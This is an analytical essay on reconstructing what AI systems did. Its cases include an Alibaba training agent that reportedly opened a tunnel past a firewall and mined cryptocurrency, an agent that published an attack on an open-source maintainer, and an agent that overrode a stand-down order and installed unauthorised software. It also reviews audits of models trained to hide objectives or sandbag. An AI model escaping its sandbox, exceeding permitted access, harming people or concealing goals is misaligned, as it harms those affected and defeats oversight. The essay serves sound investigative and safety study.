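For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, including passages the company withheld from the published one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

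Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They concluded from some of the withheld examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

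Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and note that they relied solely on the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together and whether the public version gave a fair picture of the internal one, but they could not check the internal report against the transcripts and other traces it was based on. A historian who finds an officer's unpublished draft is in a similar position, because the draft is still the officer's account, even though it may contain admissions that the officer later cut.

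METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports also assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI systems automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

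Evaluators need an agreed way to measure risk as well as better access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's tests may show only that the model learned in training to pass them. Tesla's claim about the snapshot was much easier to disprove because a single file was enough.

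METR had much wider access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's August report had set an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress and judged, with reduced confidence, that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But after seeing extensive private data, METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

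Readers cannot check most of the evidence for that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has a second account from people outside the developer who saw the records, but must trust their reading of them.

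## How can separate records be matched to show what a system did?

Readers who cannot inspect an organisation's records have more reason to believe its account if two separate systems recorded the same events. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba matched records in this way to trace a security alarm to an AI agent on its own training servers. The team describes the search briefly in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about building an agent model called ROME.

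### From a firewall alarm to an agent

During reinforcement learning, the team's software gives an agent huge numbers of practice tasks. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other computers. The software saves everything the agent does.

The first warning came from outside this software. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors and filters network traffic, reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. The traffic included what looked like attempts to reach internal systems and what looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

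The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, suspecting misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, which made a single passing fault less likely. The source was still unknown, because a misconfigured rule could explain how the traffic got out but not what was sending it.

The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the server and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the researchers found the tool calls that had led to the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It had also used processors meant for training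 to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why the match is persuasive

The firewall and the training software kept their records for different purposes. The firewall checks for forbidden traffic and has no information about the agent's tasks. The training software saves the agent's actions to score them, whether or not they break a network rule. The two records are like a cartridge case and a bullet, which mark the two ends of one shot. A fault in the firewall would be unlikely to put a matching tool call in the training record.

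A simple calculation shows how strong such a match can be. The paper gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose there is one agent, it uses tools 30% of the time, and the firewall sends ten alerts. If the alerts have nothing to do with the agent, each has a 0.3 chance of falling in a period of tool use. The chance that all ten do is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million.

However, this treats the ten alerts as ten separate events, and the team described the first ones as a burst. A single faulty program could set off several alerts within a minute, and if one of them falls in a period of tool use, the others probably will too. If the ten alerts were really three bursts, the chance is

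0.3³ = 0.027

or about 1 in 37.

If the agent was responsible, all the alerts should coincide with its tool use. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 37 for three bursts, compared with about 170,000 for ten separate alerts. A ratio of 37 raises even odds to a probability of 97%, but an investigator who started with odds of 1 to 20 that the agent was responsible would reach only 65%. The number of separate bursts matters much more than the number of alerts, and the paper doesn't report either.

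### What else could make the records agree?

The calculation also assumes a single agent, whereas the team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. With just ten agents, each using tools 30% of the time and independently of the others, at least one would be using tools 97% of the time. There would be about a 75% chance that ten unrelated alerts all coincided with some agent's tool use. With thousands of agents, a match in time alone is useless as evidence. The investigator also has to show that the alert and the tool call came from the same sandbox, or at least the same server. The team refers to "specific episodes", which suggests that it did this, but the paper doesn't explain how.

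Busy periods can also make unrelated records match. *Let It Flow* explains that activity peaks just after the system sends updated weights to the agents, when many new attempts begin together, and then drops until only a few slow attempts are left. Traffic unrelated to the agent's choices could follow the same pattern, for example if a faulty program contacted an outside server whenever a sandbox started. If 80% of that program's traffic fell in periods of tool use, three bursts would all match about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the likelihood ratio would fall from 37 to about 2.

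Anyone with the logs could test for this by shifting all the alert times by the same amount, so that each alert lands at a similar point in a different training cycle, and counting the matches again. If the shifted alerts match nearly as often as the real ones, the original match is weak evidence of a link.

The clocks on the two systems may also disagree. According to the paper, the stage in which agents attempt their tasks can last hundreds of seconds, so an error of five minutes could pair an alert with the wrong episode. A fixed error is more likely to hide a real match than to create a false one, but the risk of a false match grows if an investigator tries many corrections and keeps the one that fits best. Timestamps can also be forged. In one scenario in *SecRespond* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that investigate break-ins, the attacker has forged the timestamp on a mining program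 to mislead anyone who reconstructs the timeline.

Finally, Alibaba Cloud ran the firewall and an Alibaba-affiliated team ran the training, so outsiders have to trust the same group of people for both records. The records could go wrong for separate technical reasons, which is the kind of independence the calculation needs, but they are not independent of Alibaba's interests.

Nothing suggests that the team invented the match, and the team had some reason to keep quiet. The same paper presents the team's sandbox software as secure and able to restrict each sandbox's network access, so reporting that forbidden traffic got out is embarrassing. But the incident also makes a good introduction to the safety training that the paper describes next. The admission is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence for the team's more dramatic descriptions of it.

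### Matching what the records contain

The team's last step, reading the model's logs, could provide much stronger evidence than the timing. If a tool call included an outside address and the firewall recorded traffic from the same server to that address a second later, a coincidence would be very unlikely, however many agents were running. The team may well have found such matches, but the paper includes no log extracts, alert times or counts, so readers can't tell whether "consistently" means three times out of three or 50 out of 60.

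*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), a report on an agent that installed 107 unauthorised software components, is easier to check because it identifies the record behind each main claim. One claim is that the agent overrode an earlier safety decision. The evidence is a message from another agent telling it to stand down, its acknowledgement, and system logs of what it did afterwards. Without the logs, the messages would suggest that the agent had complied, while the logs alone would show the installation but not the earlier instruction to stop.

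Sometimes two logs are not enough. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of a research assistant that put incorrect information in one report but handled other tasks correctly. Its log recorded the steps a user might describe (its plan, the web pages it used and its requests to the model's provider) but not the operations of the underlying program. To find the cause of the problem, the analyst also had to trace how data could move through the program's source code.

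### What had the agent been asked to do?

The match between the firewall and the training record concerns what happened. Most of the public argument about ROME has been about why.

The incident drew little attention until March 2026, about two months after the paper came out. A widely discussed forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, said the model had worked out that money would help it complete its task. The paper doesn't say this. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which could mean that the agent sought resources for some purpose, or just that the behaviour was a by-product of using tools.

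Commenters on the post objected that nobody had confirmed the incident. They discussed whether an outsider had planted instructions for the agent, an employee had used the model to mine cryptocurrency, or the team had made the story up. The timing can't distinguish planted instructions from spontaneous misbehaviour (the likelihood ratio is 1), because an agent following such instructions would make the same tool calls at the same moments. The team reports that the task prompts had not asked for mining or for the outside connection, but the agent might have read such an instruction somewhere else, such as in a file. The saved context windows would be the best place to look.

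The paper doesn't make clear whether the model was ROME. One commenter noticed that the passage appears in the part about preparing training data, before the part about training. The team used stronger models, including Claude and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, to produce examples for ROME to learn from, and one of these might have been responsible. But the passage also refers to reinforcement learning and to records from it, which suggests that the model was ROME.

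Another complaint was that a commercial detector had classified the passage as AI-written, unlike most of the paper. Commenters disagreed about the detector's reliability. Even if the detector was right, the incident could still be real, since researchers often use a model to polish their English. But it would be unwise to base a theory of the agent's motives on a phrase that a language model may have written.

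Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the research team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the news site's questions. A later reply on X, which a commenter on the forum post attributed to Alibaba, gave a less dramatic explanation. According to the reply, the model was assigned a security audit to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, but it "went off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process for the scenario.

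This is plausible, and the records would still match if it were true. Reinforcement learning often repeats the same task many times, so one badly designed audit task could also explain why the alerts kept returning. But the explanation doesn't fit parts of the paper well. The paper describes processors actually being diverted and costs rising, whereas a simulated miner need not earn anything or use much computing power. It is also unclear why an agent staging a mining scenario would need a hidden connection to an outside computer. The reply is another account from an interested party, and releasing the task prompt and the log of a single episode would do much more to settle the question.

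Later reports add very little evidence. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* retells the paper, says it is unclear what triggered the mining, and speculates that ROME's training data covered the subject. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, repeats the team's version in an AI-generated summary. In explaining why the event counts as an incident, the entry mentions a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which has nothing to do with ROME. Axios had mentioned such a lawsuit as background, so the entry probably drew on the Axios article or a similar one. Like the histories that repeated the story of bad water at Malpais Spring, these reports all seem to depend on one source.

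### An agent seen only from outside

When an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, he had neither of the sets of records that the ROME team had. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to the code through GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires human involvement in new contributions. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

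Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious. It calls the author an "alleged" agent and points out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was clearly human. Press accounts were not a safe substitute for evidence either, since the technology site Ars Technica had published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

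In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh first wrote that someone might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its "soul" document, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality, or that the agent might have retaliated without being told to. He asked whether anyone could analyse the public timestamps of the account's GitHub activity.

A reader named Robert Lehmann sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet and showed him how to collect the data. Shambaugh then gathered a fuller set and published it for others to check. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

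Software was almost certainly doing most of the work. The time of the attack is weak evidence of this by itself, because a person can easily sit at a computer for eight hours. The other 51 hours are stronger evidence, because nobody works at regular intervals for two and a half days without sleep. Several people could have taken turns, but that seems like a lot of effort for an obscure account. Shambaugh also noted that the account published long posts, one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them.

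Shambaugh called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is good evidence that no human was typing each action, but much weaker evidence that no human ordered the attack. An operator could have sent a one-line instruction on Tuesday night and done nothing more, and the public record would have looked the same. A reader named Daniel Feenberg made this objection in a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier's piece about the case. He argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

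Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have suggested where the operator lived. He decided the plot was uninformative because the agent spent much of its time replying to people, so its busiest hours probably reflected when American GitHub users were awake. As in the busy-period problem, other people's habits can create a pattern that looks like the suspect's own.

### What only the operator could add

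The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The statement included details that the GitHub data could not provide. The operator had scheduled reminders for the agent to check for replies, find projects and submit code. They had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "respond how you want".

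The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. One sentence of their statement says they did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests a "not" is missing. By their account, they only told the agent to "act more professional" after it reported the negative reaction.

The operator also released the soul document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it contained no instruction to attack anyone. A copy the agent had posted matches the operator's version, apart from several missing lines at the end. This is weak corroboration, because both copies came from a system the operator controlled. The operator also did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own soul document, so either the operator or the agent could have written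 those lines.

Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave each a probability:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | How public activity times bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | They fit well |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | They fit equally well |
| A human was pretending to be an agent | 5% | 59 hours of regular activity make this unlikely |

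The figures are Shambaugh's personal judgment, and he was the victim, though he set out the evidence on each side in detail. He had to rely on weaker clues to separate the first two explanations. The agent later apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be odd if its operator wanted to cause trouble. But the operator waited six days to come forward and stayed anonymous. Someone had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which gave a possible profit motive, but it appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread, so Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely to be behind it.

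The agent's own account was little help. It commented that the operator's guidance came only after the incident, which matches the operator's statement, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight.

OpenClaw saves session transcripts, so a better record may have existed on the operator's machine. A complete transcript could have shown whether the operator sent an instruction before the attack, and perhaps who added "Don't stand down". Checking the transcript against the public GitHub times would also have made it harder for the operator to pass off an invented one as real. Shambaugh asked for the history of the soul document before the operator came forward, but he never obtained any activity logs beyond GitHub's.

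Outsiders can sometimes create new evidence by contacting a system while it is active. In October 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent admitted that AI agents it was testing had tried to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days, trying to find out which gate visitors to a zoo use. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that researchers hid a message for the agents while they were still active, and that the agents wrote back. Such a reply is a new trace that the researchers can date exactly, and it shows that something on the other end was reading and responding to text. Only Tencent's admission established whose agents they were and that they were part of a test.

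## What can a model's weights show about its past?

Shambaugh never obtained the session transcript that might have shown whether anyone ordered the attack on him. The weights of the models behind the agent would not have shown this, because ordinary use does not change them. A developer trains a model, saves the weights, and loads the same copy for every request. When the furniture wholesaler's assistant deleted the customer database at 18:43 on Friday, its weights did not change, so they contain no trace of the manager's message, the tool calls or the deletion.

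The weights are therefore closer to the carbine than to the spent cartridge case. They show even less about use than a carbine does, because a barrel wears slightly with every shot, while running a model leaves its weights unchanged. A firearms examiner may still find a filed-down trigger that explains why a gun went off, though not when or at whom. Similarly, an investigator can examine the weights for tendencies that training put there, such as finishing office tasks without stopping to ask. The weights may also show whether a developer that says it built a model from scratch actually started from someone else's.

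A later model's weights may contain traces of an incident if its developer trains it on the logs or on news reports, but those traces would not be in the weights of the model that did the harm.

### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

Suppose the firm that sold the assistant took a general-purpose model and fine-tuned it for office work. An investigator with a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and another from after it could subtract one set of weights from the other, but the result would be billions of small differences with no obvious meaning. It is often more informative to run both checkpoints on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its next word. At any point in the text, the difference is

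δ = h(after) − h(before)

where each h is the list of activations at the same place in the two models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each sample. They then averaged δ across samples at each of the five positions. The samples had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so differences peculiar to one sample mostly averaged out, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuning had added regardless of the text.

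The researchers turned this push into words in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a model that was processing a simple pattern of repeated words, and noted which words the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added an enlarged version of the push to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered an everyday request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial-advice model wrote about high-growth stocks.

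The researchers tried the method on 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. An AI agent then tried to identify what each model had learned. It found the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the results of the comparison and could ask five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. On details, the first agent earned a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

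In the cat example, the model's fine-tuning data consisted only of sequences of numbers, so an investigator who read it would have found no mention of cats. The agent identified cats from the model's activations without asking any questions.

### Why real training is harder to read

Minder and colleagues present their success partly as a warning, because they think test models like these are unrealistic. Each model was fine-tuned on one narrow subject, so a constant push towards that subject could improve its performance in training. When the researchers cancelled this push in three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that the push was a side effect of overly narrow training.

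Broader training is much harder to detect. Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no visible trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the signal considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much unrelated text as narrow data. When the amounts were equal, the agents' average grades were no longer higher than the grade for naming the general subject.

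Commercial assistants usually learn from a broad mix of tasks. If the wholesaler's assistant had learned its habit of not asking from a small share of its practice jobs, the average difference between the checkpoints might show only that it had trained for office work. Such a result would be weak evidence that the training was harmless.

The comparison also needs a suitable earlier checkpoint, though not necessarily the one from immediately before the fine-tuning. For five of the false facts, Minder and colleagues used an older checkpoint from before the model was trained to chat, and the agent did about as well. So when a company has built its product on a model that anyone can download, outsiders can use the public version as the earlier checkpoint.

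If the only earlier checkpoint comes from the company under investigation, the investigator has to trust the company's account of what it is. If that checkpoint already contained the bad habit, subtracting its weights from the later ones would hide the habit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that whoever holds the weights save checkpoints, record how each one descends from the last, and hash and sign the files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the weights changes the code. If the seller had given an outsider the hash before the incident, the outsider could confirm that nobody had altered the checkpoint since, but not that the wholesaler's assistant used this version.

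### Can investigators find what training has hidden?

An investigator may suspect that training went wrong without knowing what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people investigate in this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automatic scoring system would rate highly, even if users would not want it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

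*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. But the result comes from a single model, and the same people could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

In their own study, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the other half. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which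 counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 52% to 58% of the time with the best tools, none of which involved looking inside the model. These tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, including some that made the target complete raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool was used to make it write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed to identify this behavior.

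Tools that read or altered activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

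Even a tool that produced the right clue did not always help. When the agent investigated a model that faked its programming solutions, one tool identified features connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for completing raw text, the agent never used it. These failures may partly reflect the limits of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap.

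AuditBench leaves two gaps that matter for real incidents. It did not test checkpoint comparison, so it is unclear whether that method would have helped with the harder models. Every model also had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that false positives were common when the UK AI Security Institute included harmless models in a similar exercise on hidden abilities.

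An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is harmless. The hardest models in AuditBench had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and audits of them succeeded 22% of the time on average. At that success rate, a clean result would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 44%, even if the audit never raised a false alarm.

### A model that could read bamboo slips

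Evidence of training has been more decisive in disputes over where a model came from. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese firm ModelBest and Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's structure and code were very similar to MiniCPM's, with some variable names changed. Llama3-V also had the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had added.

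These similarities are strong evidence that someone copied the code, but much weaker evidence that they copied the weights, because many separately trained models can use the same published design. Firearms examiners would treat such similarities as class characteristics.

On 2 June ModelBest reported that both models could read characters from a collection of bamboo slips from China's Warring States period, more than 2,000 years ago, and that they made the same mistakes. This evidence was closer to an individual characteristic. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning the slips and labelling each character by hand, and they had never published the data.

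The shared mistakes are better evidence than the shared correct answers, since any two competent readers will agree when they are both right. But two readers who had never met might both confuse a pair of characters that look almost the same, so a shared arbitrary error, such as a slip in the private labels, would be stronger evidence.

The two students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. This admission covers only the design. The bamboo slips are evidence of more than a similar design, but distillation could explain them without any copying of weights. In distillation, a team would have trained its own model on MiniCPM's answers, and that model might have learned both the ability and the errors. Comparing the weights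 could distinguish these explanations, because a distilled model imitates the original's answers without inheriting its weights.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's interests were hard to judge. Its paper lists six names, while TMTPost (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. But the accusation was based on the weights of two downloadable models, so readers could check it themselves.

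Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) describe their method for comparing models in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer has four large tables of weights, or matrices, for attention. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives one curve for each of the four types of matrix. They rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means the same shape and 0 means no relationship.

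Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs. The method also gave sensible results for models with a known history. The curves stayed nearly the same when Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model, and very similar when Alibaba converted a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. Yoon and colleagues suspected Huawei of making this kind of conversion.

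The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying it had developed Pangu independently and had not started from another company's model. Critics also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests that Huawei's programmers reused some of Alibaba's code, which open-source licences can permit. Like Llama3-V's tokenizer, the notice is poor evidence about the weights.

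Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that people debated Pangu's correlation of 0.927 for days until someone compared it with the figures for unrelated models. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models of different sizes from one company can score nearly as high as Pangu did. A second company that followed a similar training recipe might also get similar curves without taking any weights. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an investigator would need to know how often this happens, and the twelve models in the group's main comparison are too few to show that.

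In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the measure as part of a study of more than 110 pairs of models. The measure correctly gave high scores to pairs that came from the same base model. But its scores for unrelated models overlapped substantially with its scores for different-sized models in the same series, so it is not good at telling these two kinds of pairs apart.

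Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement, "spectral energy", that separated these groups better. For a matrix of N numbers that average zero, spectral energy is the standard deviation multiplied by √N. Since a matrix's weights usually average close to zero, the old and new measures produce curves of nearly the same shape. The main difference is that the new measure also includes the feed-forward matrices, which make up much of the rest of each layer. HonestAGI had also compared those matrices and reported that Pangu's closely matched Qwen's. The evidence favours the accusation, but all of it consists of similarities in shape that a shared recipe might also produce.

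### The random numbers a model starts from

A better individual characteristic comes from the start of training, when the developer's software fills the weights with random numbers. Two companies can use the same design and even the same data, but their models will start from different random numbers unless one company begins with the other's weights. These numbers are like the small flaws that manufacturing leaves on a firing pin.

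Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small parts of the computation that have no natural order, so if two models started independently, unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other. The test matches each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second. Most units match the unit with the same number if one model comes from the other, but the matches are in random order if the models are independent. The researchers can therefore calculate how likely independent models are to produce matches this orderly.

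The researchers tried the test on 21 models of the same design, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. The chance of such a match between independent models was too small for the computer to represent. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different starting weights, much as an examiner might fire two guns from one production line, and the test did not classify them as related. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

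By contrast, comparing the models' outputs was misleading. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than some independently trained models did. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The two teams overlap but used different models. Similar behaviour is therefore usually a class characteristic, and the bamboo-slip evidence was persuasive only because no other developer had the data.

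A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that compares two sets of activations, which any such renumbering should shuffle in the same way. This version also works on models of different designs, and it still found the connection after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. Its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, although it performed well on 141 independent pairs. A clear match between Pangu and Qwen on this test would have been much stronger evidence than similar curves.

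Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, built their tool with such disputes in mind. They consider a false accusation the worst error it could make. The tool names no parent when the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Even a positive result describes the weights only as "statistically consistent" with descent from another model. In a small test, the tool found the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was documented, and it made no false accusations in 107 comparisons.

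This caution makes the tool miss some models that are related. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded an earlier model from 32 layers to 48. No method that compares only weights, including this one, can detect distillation. If Llama3-V's creators had trained a separate model on MiniCPM's answers, these tests would have classified the two models as independent, and the shared mistakes would have been the better evidence.

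### What later training covers up

Traces of a model's starting weights can survive a lot of further training. One model Zhu and colleagues tested, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Its connection to Llama 2 was still unmistakable.

Traces of particular training data fade more. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped and written over but still faintly shows the older writing. Recent training text tends to leave a stronger trace in a model than earlier text. The researchers therefore took passages from an original model's training data and measured the probability a suspect model assigned to each one. If the suspect is descended from the original, it should generally assign higher probabilities to passages that came later in the original's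 training. If it is independent, its probabilities should be unrelated to the order of the passages, provided that the original developer shuffled the data at random.

The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, a relationship as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million times. The test doesn't require the suspect model's weights, but it does require the order of the original training data, which perhaps only the developer has. The pattern is also visible only across many passages, because results for single passages vary too much, so an investigator could not use it to find out when a model learned from one particular document.

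Investigators of an AI incident usually want to know about a specific habit rather than a model's ancestry, and evidence of a habit is easier to obscure. Suppose the developer responds to the wholesaler's complaint by training the model to ask before it deletes anything. The starting-weights test would still link the new version to the old one. But unless someone had kept the version running on Friday, an investigator could no longer examine the habit as it was when the assistant deleted the database.

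## What if the logs have been edited?

Once the developer has replaced the model that deleted the wholesaler's database, the logs are the best remaining evidence of what happened on Friday evening. Their value as evidence depends on whether anyone has changed them since.

People disturb battlefields too. One souvenir hunter took a hundred cartridge cases from Last Stand Hill, but he took what he could see and had no stake in whether Custer's men had kept their formation. To forge even one case, someone would have needed the right firing-pin mark and a way to bury it without visibly disturbing the soil.

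Suppose the assistant's log for 18:42 shows that the real customer database was labelled "live". An administrator at the firm that sold the assistant could change "live" to "test", which would shift the blame to the wholesaler. The new word would look exactly as if the software had written it. A log's owner may therefore be able to change a chosen item without leaving a trace, which hardly anyone can do on a battlefield. The owner can also choose in advance not to record the item.

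Even a small chance of editing makes a record much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the database server's record of a label change had a likelihood ratio of 20, which raised the probability of operator error from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the seller runs that server, and there is a 10% chance that it would add such an entry if the entry were not already there. The probability of seeing the entry rises from 0.6 to 0.64 if there was an operator error, and from 0.03 to about 0.13 if there was not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 5, so the entry now raises the probability of operator error from 50% to only 83%.

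### Who could change a branch's accounts?

The Post Office Horizon affair in Britain shows what can happen when people treat an editable record as proof. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in its branches in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it.

Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to count their cash and stock every four or five weeks and enter the totals. If Horizon calculated that there should have been more, they had to make up the difference, either at once or, for amounts above £150, over time. They could not open for the next period until they had dealt with the shortfall. Horizon's designers deliberately left out a button for disputing a figure.

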